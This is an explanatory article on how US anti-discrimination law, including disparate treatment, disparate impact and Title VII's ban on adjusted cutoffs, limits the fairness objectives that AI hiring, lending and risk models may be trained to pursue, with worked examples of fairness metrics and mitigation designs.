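# How anti-discrimination law limits the values an AI system may be trained to pursue

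## Values in training and the two legal ideas of discrimination

Anti-discrimination law restricts decisions based on race, sex, religion, age and similar characteristics, known as protected attributes. In the United States, it rests on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and on a group of civil rights statutes, most importantly the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Legislators wrote those statutes for human decision makers, but courts and regulators now also apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that rank job applicants, set loan terms and screen tenants. Developers have to choose what these systems should aim for, such as accurate prediction alone or accurate prediction together with similar results for men and women. Some of these aims are clearly lawful and some are clearly unlawful, but lawyers disagree about many others.

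### How a system acquires values

Suppose an employer wants software to rank job applicants. The software's developer gathers records of past employees. Each record lists facts about a person, such as schooling and earlier jobs, and carries a label, the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as whether the person stayed for at least a year. The model starts with arbitrary internal settings and calculates the probability of that outcome for each record. A formula called the training objective measures the mismatch between these probabilities and the labels as a single number, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the settings to make that number smaller.

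In a common version of the formula, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. Suppose the model gave an employee a 0.9 probability of staying. The penalty is about 0.11 if she stayed and about 2.30 if she left. Training to reduce these penalties over thousands of records moves the model towards whatever combination of facts best separates the people who stayed from the people who left.

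A system's value, in this engineering sense, is whatever its training rewards, whether or not the model understands or wants anything. If the label is length of service, the model will give high scores to applicants who are likely to stay. If the label is a supervisor's rating, it will give high scores to applicants who resemble people supervisors have liked. The choice of label can therefore decide who gets the job. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes this point about prediction models generally, tracing unequal results between groups to the outcome variable itself, even where the developers intended no such results. People also select the training data and, for the most part, produce it. Harned and Wallach argued in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (2020) that a model that learns from biased records will make biased predictions. If supervisors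 used to rate women lower than men for the same work, a model trained on those ratings will learn to score women lower too.

Developers can also make the training objective take groups into account directly, by adding a penalty that grows with some measured difference between them. In experiments reported in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), such a penalty lowered the whole distribution of measured differences, although the difference still varied substantially between retrainings of the model.

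A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, acquires its values in two stages. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and picks up the habits and attitudes of the people who wrote it. Human raters or another AI model then compare possible answers to the same question, and developers train the language model to make answers like the preferred one more likely.

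A written statement of principles can steer that second stage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new version of its statement, called a constitution, in January 2026. Fortune (2026) described the company's training method, in which the model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own responses, so that the developer does not depend on human feedback alone. Claude also uses the document to generate training material: conversations to which the principles might apply, responses that fit them, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings do roughly the same job as the labels in the hiring model, because they turn the written principles into something that training rewards.

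However, the sentence is only loosely connected to the model's behaviour. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may depart from the constitution. The law professor Yuval Shany complains in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution gives little context on how Anthropic builds it into training. A published principle is therefore good evidence of what a developer wanted but weaker evidence of how the model treats people.

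### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. The first, disparate treatment, means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, contains the standard formulation. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* section, an employer may not refuse to hire, dismiss or otherwise discriminate against any individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A separate statute protects older workers, and a case under it gives a simple example of disparate treatment. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these employment laws, sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired tutors to teach online from home. According to the EEOC (2025), the company had programmed its application software to reject women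 aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants as a result. HR Dive reported that one applicant was rejected immediately after giving her real date of birth, but was offered an interview when she sent the same application about a day later with a more recent date. The company denied the allegations and settled for $365,000.

The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that the complaint alleged only a question about date of birth and an automatic cut-off, with no learning involved, though press accounts often presented the case as one about AI. A learned model that received age as an input and marked older applicants down would raise the same legal issue, and the use of age might be easier to prove. People seldom admit to using race, as Harned and Wallach observe, but anyone able to inspect a model can see that race is among its inputs and is being used,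 unless the model is too complex to interpret or its owner keeps the workings secret. Liability does not depend on hostility, because courts treat an explicit use of race as intentional whether the motive was malicious or benign. Race also need not be the only ground for the decision. There is a limited and contested exception for affirmative action, the American name for measures that favour or assist a disadvantaged group.

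Disparate impact concerns a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. The idea entered US law in 1971 with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*. Duke Power had required employees to have a high school education or pass a standardised intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion in which the Justice Department's legal advisers attack the doctrine, recounts these facts. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Title VII was aimed at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

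Congress confirmed this kind of liability by statute in 1991. A claimant must first show that a particular practice causes the unequal effect. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that works equally well and has a less unequal effect, but that the employer refuses to adopt.

A model can produce the same pattern without anyone designing it. In 2012 the copier company Xerox, hoping to keep its staff longer, bought hiring recommendations from a software firm named Evolv. Evolv's system did not receive applicants' race. Harned and Wallach recount that one of its best predictors of how long a person would stay was the distance between home and office. Where people live often correlates strongly with race, so distance could act as a proxy, a neutral fact that stands in for a protected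 attribute. Xerox had distance withheld from the system as well. The training objective was innocent, and the prediction was accurate, since people with long commutes did leave sooner.

European Union law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) summarises direct discrimination as less favourable treatment on a protected ground, and indirect discrimination as particular disadvantage from an apparently neutral practice that has no objective justification.

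### The purposes behind the two rules

Two views of what anti-discrimination law is for lie behind these rules. Under anticlassification, it is wrong to sort people by group at all. Each applicant has a claim to be assessed as an individual, and race or sex is an arbitrary basis for that assessment. Under antisubordination, the wrong is keeping a group down, and the law should work against such hierarchies even when that means considering group membership. The legal scholars Balkin and Siegel (2003) posed the choice between the two views as a question in the subtitle of *The American Civil Rights Tradition*.

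For much of the law's history, nobody had to choose between anticlassification and antisubordination. Racially segregated schools were wrong under both views, because they assigned every child by race and also marked Black children as inferior. The two views conflict over remedies. If an employer adds points to the scores of applicants from a group that past employers shut out, the practice is wrong under anticlassification because it sorts people by race, while antisubordination may permit or even recommend it. A test that ignores race but excludes most Black applicants for no good reason is wrong under antisubordination but may be acceptable under anticlassification.

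Disparate treatment roughly serves anticlassification, and disparate impact roughly serves antisubordination. The Supreme Court described the aim of the employment provisions in group terms, as removing barriers that had favoured white employees over others. But disparate impact can also help detect intentional discrimination. An employer who wants to exclude a group without saying so will pick a neutral-looking requirement that excludes it, and an unexplained disparity may be the only evidence. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts disparate impact solely on this basis, as evidence that suggests hidden intent, and rejects liability for effects alone. How much one should worry about a model like Evolv's depends heavily on which view of disparate impact one takes, since the disparity there arose from a correlation in the data and does not point to a hidden motive.

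The Supreme Court has been divided between these two ideas for decades. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, found that the justices who held the deciding votes took a third position, upholding some race-conscious remedies and restricting others out of concern about social divisiveness. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, note that machine learning research has concentrated on anticlassification and neglected antisubordination. Computer scientists have mostly made this choice without much argument. They also tend to equate disparate treatment with the presence of a protected variable, which leaves out intent, and disparate impact with any unequal outcome, which leaves out justification.

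### Whom the law binds

The Constitution's equal protection guarantee binds governments, so it applies to a state agency that uses a model to allocate benefits but not to a private company that uses the same model to hire. It prohibits purposeful discrimination. Since *Washington v. Davis* in 1976, a neutral public policy does not violate equal protection merely because it burdens one race more than another. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, under which the classification must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

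Anti-discrimination statutes apply to private parties. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes. According to the federal housing department (HUD, 2026), the Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, so it binds landlords and mortgage lenders. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending more widely. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act applies to recipients of federal money, including nearly all universities and many schools.

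These statutes differ on disparate impact. Title VII includes it in its text. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it too, as the housing agencies' association NCSHA notes. Title VI covers only intentional discrimination. The position on credit is unsettled. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported that the federal consumer finance regulator had abandoned disparate impact, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) left open whether courts would agree. The regulator's rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, is part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact that began with an executive order in 2025 and includes the Justice Department opinion of June 2026. However, the opinion does not change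 Title VII itself, and Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, stressed that private claimants may still sue.

Nearly all of these rules concern what someone does to a person: refusing a job, a flat, a loan or a place at school. Whatever values a model was trained to pursue, it has no such effect on anyone until it is used. The law therefore constrains training through the uses of the model, although some recent laws and government policies address models' values directly. Title VII has little bearing on a general-purpose language model that drafts letters, but it matters a great deal once an employer uses the model to rank CVs. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that Title VII's test for any screening device, whether it measures what the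 job requires, applies to software that scores résumés.

Although the constraint is indirect, it can substantially affect how a system is designed. Chien and colleagues examined 15 legal actions over algorithms. One ended in a 2022 settlement over housing advertisements on Facebook, which required its owner, Meta, to stop using attributes such as race and sex in ad targeting and to develop a non-discriminatory alternative. The duty to redesign the system mattered more than the civil penalty of $115,054, which was the highest the Fair Housing Act allowed but a trivial sum for Meta. In another action, job applicants sued Workday, the company that supplies a screening tool, so a developer cannot assume that only the employer using its product will face claims.

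### The central conflict

A goal such as "select men and women at similar rates" refers to groups, so checking whether a model meets it requires knowing or estimating which applicants are men and which are women. Reaching the goal often requires the same information, because deleting a protected attribute leaves its proxies in place, as Xerox discovered. Yet the ban on disparate treatment restricts attention to group membership. According to Harned and Wallach, Title VII and technical work on reducing bias have the same aim but opposite methods, since Title VII forbids the explicit use of race in a decision and the technical work needs access to race. How much attention to group membership the law allows remains in dispute. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman holds that using race to choose which other factors go into a model is not necessarily disparate treatment, and *The Overstated Cost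 of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* adopts her view. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A related question is now before the Supreme Court, which in October 2026 took up a challenge to a Maryland school district's admissions policy, according to *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026). The policy never mentions race, but the suing parents say it aims to admit more Black and Latino pupils at the expense of Asian Americans. The justices will consider whether such challengers must show that the policy harmed their group disproportionately.

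## Fairness goals written as training objectives

Training can reward only what a developer has expressed as a number, so a goal such as "treat men and women fairly" must first become a formula. Most of the many formulas researchers have proposed compare groups by how often their members receive the favourable decision, how often the model is wrong about them, or how reliable a favourable decision is. A model can rarely treat groups equally on all three measures at once.

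### A hiring example

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants and 200 interview places. A model estimates each applicant's probability of being qualified, and the employer interviews the 200 with the highest scores. Assessors later judge whether each of the 1,000 applicants is qualified. A group's base rate is the share of its members whom the assessors judge qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
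| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified (base rate) | 180 (30%) | 80 (20%) |
| Selected | 150 | 50 |
| Qualified people among those selected | 120 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 25% | 12.5% |
| Share of qualified people selected | 67% | 50% |
| Share of unqualified people selected | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |

In the formulas below, P means "the proportion" and the upright bar means "among". Equal selection rates, which researchers call demographic parity or statistical parity, require that

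P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B).

The model fails this test because group B's selection rate is half of group A's. It also fails the four-fifths rule, an EEOC guideline under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (Narla, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026).

Equal error rates, or equalised odds, compare people who have the same rating but belong to different groups:

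P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B), and
P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B).

The upper line shows the true positive rate, and the lower line shows the false positive rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) also defines a looser goal, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates across groups. In lending, this would mean that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The hiring model also fails to meet this goal, because it identifies two thirds of the qualified people in A but only half of those in B.

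Equal predictive value, or predictive parity, looks only at the people selected:

P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B).

The model passes this test exactly, so an interviewer has no reason to expect less of a candidate from B than of one from A. The employer could therefore cite accurate figures to call the model fair, but a qualified applicant from B could reply, just as accurately, that she had a 50% chance of an interview and would have had a 67% chance in A.

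To equalise selection rates with the same 200 places, the employer must take 20% of each group, which means 120 people from A and 80 from B. To lose as few qualified people as possible, it drops the 30 lowest-scoring people selected from A and adds the 30 highest-scoring people rejected from B. Suppose 15 of the people dropped and 12 of the people added are qualified. The employer now interviews 157 qualified people instead of 160. Predictive value becomes 87.5% in A and 65% in B, so it is no longer equal. The employer now selects 58% of the qualified people in A and 65% of those in B, so the gap in true positive rates remains but now favours B instead of A.

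### Why the measures conflict

A different choice of 200 people would not have solved the problem, as a short calculation shows. Take a group of n people with base rate p. The number of qualified people selected is n × p × the true positive rate (TPR). Write PPV for predictive value. For every qualified person selected, the model also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people, which at 80% is one for every four. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified people selected. Dividing that by the n × (1 − p) unqualified people in the group gives the false positive rate (FPR):

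FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A the false positive rate is 3/7 × 1/4 × 2/3, or 7.1%, and for group B it is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 3.1%, as in the table. If a better model had a predictive value of 80% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, the last two factors would be identical, but p/(1 − p) would still differ. The false positive rates would then be 6.4% and 3.75%. When base rates differ, a useful model can equalise the predictive value, true positive rate and false positive rate only if it never selects an unqualified person.

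Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived this equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk score. Northpointe, the tool's developer, answered that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years. Both sides had reported their own measure correctly. Because these base rates differed, a score that was equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping the score equally reliable would have meant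 missing about 70% of the Black defendants who did reoffend.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probability scores, before anyone applies a cutoff. They required a score to mean the same thing in each group, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 are qualified in A and in B. They also required qualified people to have the same average score in both groups, and unqualified people to have the same average score in both groups. A scoring system can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the same proportion of each group is qualified. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judgement.

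Equal selection rates also conflict with the other goals. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The selection rates are then equal only when the base rates match or when the model selects unqualified people as readily as qualified ones. Even a perfect model would select 30% of A and 20% of B. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses equal selection rates and equal error rates as a pair of goals, in both directions.

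The practical effect of the impossibility results depends on how exact the equality has to be. Suppose a model selects 60% of the qualified and 5% of the unqualified in each group of the hiring example. Its selection rates are 21.5% and 16%, and its predictive values are 84% and 75%. Every gap is below ten percentage points, the margin that, according to Narla, researchers commonly accept for selection rates. Yet the ratio between the selection rates is 0.74, which fails the four-fifths rule. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models had small gaps on formally incompatible measures. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) used group-specific cutoffs to approximately satisfy all three goals at once on COMPAS and on income data, with a loss of accuracy close to the theoretical minimum.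 The impossibility results rule out exact equality, but they leave more room for approximate equality the closer the base rates are.

A model that passes several fairness tests may still be unfair in a way that none of them measures. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite list of tests can rule this out, because groups can always differ in some respect the list omits.

### When the label is wrong

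Error rates and predictive value are both calculated as if the assessors' ratings were correct. Suppose the assessors overlooked a third of the qualified people in group B, so the real number is 120, not 80. Then both groups have a base rate of 30%, and the apparent conflict between the measures came from the ratings. An audit that used the same ratings would not detect the problem.

Chouldechova gives the same warning about COMPAS. The records show who came to the attention of the police again, not who reoffended. In FBI figures for 2015, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, comparing the two groups' error rates may mislead.

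An experiment by Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, suggests that wrong labels combined with proxies could be far more harmful than the better-known problem of missing data. They altered the training records in seven datasets, covering subjects such as income, credit and medical images, and tested each model on unaltered data. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, in some runs all of them, changed favourable labels in that group to unfavourable ones, and strengthened or weakened the proxies. Removing people led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume.

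### Six designs

A developer who wants to reduce a gap between groups can intervene in the data, in the training objective or in the final decisions. Six designs cover the main possibilities:

1. Delete the protected attribute from the data.
2. Withhold the attribute from the model and use it only to audit the results.
3. Rebalance the training data, or add to it.
4. Change the target that the model predicts.
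5. Add a fairness constraint during training, but keep the model attribute-blind at prediction.
6. Set a separate cutoff for each group.

Developers can combine several of these, and the designs do not all have the same legal standing.

Design 1, deleting the attribute, is the simplest. The developer removes the column that records sex or race and trains as usual, but proxies remain in the other columns, as they did at Xerox. For example, Ceccon and colleagues note that a name on a CV or a person's browsing history can reveal gender.

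In an audit (design 2), the developer trains the model without the attribute, then uses the attribute to calculate each group's selection rate before deciding whether to release the model. The *pymetrics audit result whitepaper* describes this process at pymetrics, a company that builds hiring models. Outside auditors examined the company's source code and confirmed that it tested models for adverse impact as it claimed, and that the resulting models met the four-fifths rule for gender and for race. An audit doesn't change the model, so a developer who finds a gap must apply another design or search for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) found that optimising for fairness in that search changes which individuals get a different decision.

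Auditing the model alone can also miss what happens around it. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that finds and shortlists candidates through a platform called TalentClue. The stages included automated processing and choices by employers and the agency's staff. The agency lacked key information about how TalentClue matched people to jobs, so it could not have done the whole audit by itself.

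Rebalancing (design 3) changes how much each training record counts. In the hiring example, 26% of all applicants are qualified. If group and qualification were unrelated, B would have 104 qualified people instead of 80, so the developer gives each of those 80 records a weight of 1.3. The developer gives qualified people in A a weight of 0.87 and adjusts the weights of unqualified people similarly. A mistake about a qualified person from B now counts more in training, and group and label are no longer related in the weighted data. The developer can achieve a similar effect by duplicating or dropping records, or can collect new ones.

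Resampling data to equalise base rates relies on labels that may be wrong. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on data from a large audit study of age discrimination, which compared employers' responses to otherwise similar applicants. The method seemed to produce parity by the usual measures, but proper measurement against the audit data showed a remaining disparity of about 10%. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), discussing the same research, notes that the measured discrimination changed direction in some conditions.

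Changing the target (design 4) deals with a suspect label by replacing it. An employer that distrusts its supervisors' ratings could instead train the model to predict scores on an anonymously marked work sample. Neither the objective nor the model refers to groups. A better target is hard to find, because the employer cares about future job performance, and usually nobody has recorded that for the people it rejected.

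A fairness constraint (design 5) alters the training objective itself. A typical version is

objective = average prediction penalty + λ × gap between groups,

where λ is a number that the developer chooses. If λ is zero, only accuracy counts, and as λ grows the program accepts more mistakes in exchange for a smaller gap. The program needs each person's group to calculate the gap. Once training ends, the settings are fixed and the model scores new applicants from the remaining facts alone.

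The gap in selection rates is hard to minimise because it changes only when somebody crosses the cutoff, and training works best with quantities that change smoothly. Developers therefore use smoother substitutes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes one option, which is to limit the covariance between group membership and score, a measure of how strongly the two rise and fall together. Another is to train a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and to penalise the first model whenever the prediction is correct.

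Separate cutoffs (design 6) change the decisions but not the scores. Suppose the employer originally interviewed everyone with at least a 45% probability of being qualified. Raising that cutoff to 55% for group A and lowering it to 35% for group B could move the 30 places. The employer has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and an applicant who scores 40% gets an interview if they are in group B but not if they are in group A.

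### The Lipton study

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argued that the fairness constraint offered an attractive but largely illusory compromise, in which a model produces more equal results without ever seeing anyone's race or sex. They began with 2,000 invented hiring records. The women had about 5 years of work experience on average and the men about 11, and past hiring depended only on experience. The records also listed hair length, which had played no part in hiring but was greater among women.

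They then trained a model with a covariance constraint of the kind described above. It nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair. As a result, it rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom the old process would have hired, and selected some long-haired men with too little experience. Hobbies, first names and career breaks could have the same effect in practice, although no real employer would knowingly enter hair length.

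The researchers next used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at rates within one percentage point of each other, so the researchers introduced discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. The remaining facts revealed little about gender. A model inferring gender from them would rank a random woman and a random man correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The constraint still worked through that weak signal, mostly helping applicants who resembled women on paper and hurting those who resembled men. Of the 43 people who lost a place because of it, 5 were women.

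Separate cutoffs did slightly better than the constraint at the same accuracy. Without any intervention, the ratio between the two groups' selection rates was 71.4%. The constraint raised it to at most 77.6%, while separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3%. With a further loss of less than 1% in accuracy, separate cutoffs raised the ratio to about 100%.

The table shows the same comparison on five public datasets. It gives the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions, where 100% means equal rates. The last column gives the ratio achieved with separate cutoffs at the same accuracy as the constrained model.

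| Prediction | Records | No constraint | Attribute-blind constraint | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 32,561 | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Response to marketing | 45,211 | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee departure | 1,470 | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer departure | 7,043 | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

On the credit data, the constraint made the ratio slightly worse and reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. The researchers acknowledge that some of these poor results reflect the particular method, which only approximates the goal. Their mathematical argument is more general. For any given number of places in each group, the most accurate choice is to take the people with the highest probabilities in that group, as separate cutoffs do. A blind model that fills the same numbers of places can at best match that accuracy.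 If the other facts fully reveal group membership, a sufficiently flexible blind model will reconstruct it and behave as if it had separate cutoffs. If they reveal it only partly, the model will favour non-members who resemble the disadvantaged group over members who don't.

The study gives only limited support for separate cutoffs. It assumes that the developer knows the true probabilities, measures accuracy against labels that may themselves be biased, and addresses selection rates but not goals such as equal opportunity. Lipton and colleagues distinguished their technical terms from the legal ones. A model that does not receive a protected attribute may still be discriminatory in law, and they described the legal status of openly using such an attribute as debated.

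### Later work on blind models and separate cutoffs

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, studied blind predictors, which are not given a person's group. They proved that the most accurate blind predictor whose results have the same distribution in two groups depends on both the ordinary prediction and an estimate of the person's group. In general, it does not keep people within a group in their original order. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) reached a similar result for equal opportunity, where the correction amounts to a prediction of the missing attribute.

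Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, extended the theory to several attributes at once, such as race and sex together, and to goals that allow a limited gap. For equal selection rates with two groups, their rule amounts to giving each applicant a personal cutoff:

cutoff = cA × P(A | record) + cB × P(B | record),

where cA and cB are constants. Take 55% and 35% as the constants. An applicant whose record suggests a 70% chance of belonging to B faces a cutoff of 41%. An applicant whose record suggests a 20% chance faces 51%, even if she does belong to B. When the model receives the attribute, each probability becomes 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to one cutoff per group. The blind model would generally need constants further apart to move the same 30 places, because its information about groups is blurred.

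*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) states that the problem with a known attribute is a special case of the problem with an inferred one. The blind constraint and separate cutoffs therefore differ mathematically in how certain the model is about a person's group, which makes it hard to defend the constraint by saying that it ignores group membership. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds that a model may equalise selection rates and still apply different logic to different groups through proxies.

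Separate cutoffs have proved less dependable than the theory implied. Narla applied them in eight evaluations, in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The method reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 cases where it had exceeded 20 percentage points, but made it worse in 3 of 4 cases where it was already below 5 points. All five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the cutoffs on data not used to train the model. This suggests that the failures came from estimating the cutoffs or measuring the gap on unsuitable data. An employer with few applicants from some group would have the same difficulty.

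Other researchers try to repair proxies before the model uses them. Sharma (2026), of the lending company Upstart, notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that lenders usually delete a variable once they identify it as a proxy, and lose accuracy as a result. Sharma proposes a test that looks for any range of a variable's values in which one group is heavily concentrated, since an average over all values can hide such a concentration. The test's threshold adjusts for the group's size. Under a fixed rule that flags a variable when 95% of the people in some range belong to the group, members of a group that makes up half the population would have to be 19 times as likely as other people to fall in that range. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, they would have to be about 614 times as likely.

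A second program then learns a correction to the variable from the applicant's other data. The system uses the protected attribute only during training. On artificial and public data, the corrected variables revealed less about group membership and still gave better predictions than deleting the variables did. But the method corrects one variable at a time, and several harmless-looking variables can still identify a group when a model combines them.

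## The US ban on using protected attributes or substitutes for them

Separate cutoffs for different groups are in theory the most accurate way to equalise selection rates, but US employment law forbids them more plainly than any other design. The law is less settled on neutral substitutes, such as a postcode chosen because of who lives there. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about school admissions that could change the law on substitutes for every public body that uses a model to choose between people.

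### Disparate treatment under Title VII

To win a disparate treatment claim, an applicant must show that an employer covered by Title VII (generally one with at least 15 employees) refused to hire her or treated her worse because of a protected attribute. Most disputes are about the words "because of". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual test as changing one thing at a time. If the employer would have decided differently about an otherwise identical person of another sex, then sex was a cause of the decision, even if there were other causes. This comparison is largely guesswork when a manager makes the decision, but if a model takes sex as an input, anyone with access to the model can change that entry and see whether the decision changes.

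In 1991, Congress eased the claimant's burden with the motivating-factor rule, which requires a claimant to prove only that a protected attribute was one of the motives for an employment practice. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, a court may still declare the practice unlawful, order the employer to stop it and award legal fees, but it cannot award damages or order the employer to hire anyone.

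Suppose a model receives race as an input and takes two points off the scores of one group. With the original cutoff of 45%, an applicant whose score falls from 46% to 44% loses her interview and can claim compensation. An applicant whose score falls from 30% to 28% would not have been interviewed anyway, so she can establish the violation but gets no damages. Under the age discrimination statute and an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts, however, private claimants must show that the attribute changed the outcome to establish a violation.

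An employer cannot justify treating women and men differently by showing that a generalisation about them is accurate. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a public employer had required women to pay 14.84% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court ruled against the employer even though the generalisation was true, because many individual women would not live as long as the average man. A developer therefore cannot justify using sex as an input by showing that it improves a model's predictions.

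When there is no direct evidence of motive, courts usually proceed in steps. The claimant shows that she was qualified and lost the job in circumstances that suggest discrimination, the employer gives a legitimate reason, and the claimant then tries to prove that the reason is false. Some appeals courts used to demand more from claimants from a majority group. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman said that her employer had passed her over for a lesbian colleague and later gave her own post to a gay man. The appeals court required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement because Title VII protects every individual, whether from a majority or a minority group. The justices did not decide whether Ames had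 suffered discrimination.

### Classifications by public bodies

Public employers must comply with both Title VII and the Constitution. In a 2022 opinion reprinted in the Association for Education Fairness' *Appendix* (2026), the federal judge Paula Xinis described three ways to prove intentional racial discrimination under the equal protection guarantee. A plaintiff can show that the government openly classifies people by race, applies a neutral rule differently to different races, or applies a neutral rule evenly but with a discriminatory purpose and effect. An open classification triggers strict scrutiny whatever the motive, so a state agency that used separate cutoffs for Black and white applicants would face that test even if it meant to help.

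Very few racial classifications survive that test. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) (*SFFA*), the Supreme Court struck down two universities' admissions policies. Hardiman (2026) summarises the reasoning in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*, a federal appeals court opinion on school admissions. One university had let race tip decisions and the other had counted it as a plus. The Court found aims such as better education through diversity too vague to be compelling, and saw no meaningful connection between them and the racial categories the universities used. Outside higher education, it had accepted only two compelling interests: remedying specific, identified instances of unlawful discrimination and avoiding serious and imminent danger in prisons. Wanting an agency's workforce to resemble the local population would not qualify, because the Court has long treated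 racial balance for its own sake as illegitimate.

Harvard is a private university that takes federal money, so the case against it rested on Title VI, which, as Hardiman notes, prohibits the same discrimination as the equal protection guarantee. Under the ruling, applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, but universities may not use essays to recreate the system the Court rejected.

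Sex classifications by government face a lighter test, called intermediate scrutiny. The government must show an important objective and a means substantially related to it. The Supreme Court also demands an "exceedingly persuasive" justification, as it did in *United States v. Virginia* (1996). Under the Constitution, a public agency therefore has a better chance of defending separate cutoffs for men and women than for racial groups. This helps little in hiring, however, because Title VII has no lighter test for sex. The statute allows employers to consider sex, religion or national origin where it is a genuine qualification for the job, but courts read that exception narrowly, and it never covers race.

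### Deletion, audits and separate cutoffs

The 1991 legislation also added section 703(l) to Title VII. When selecting people for jobs or promotion, employers may not adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cutoffs for them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to state employment offices that had been reporting results on a general aptitude test as percentiles within the applicant's own racial group, so two people with the same number of right answers could receive different scores.

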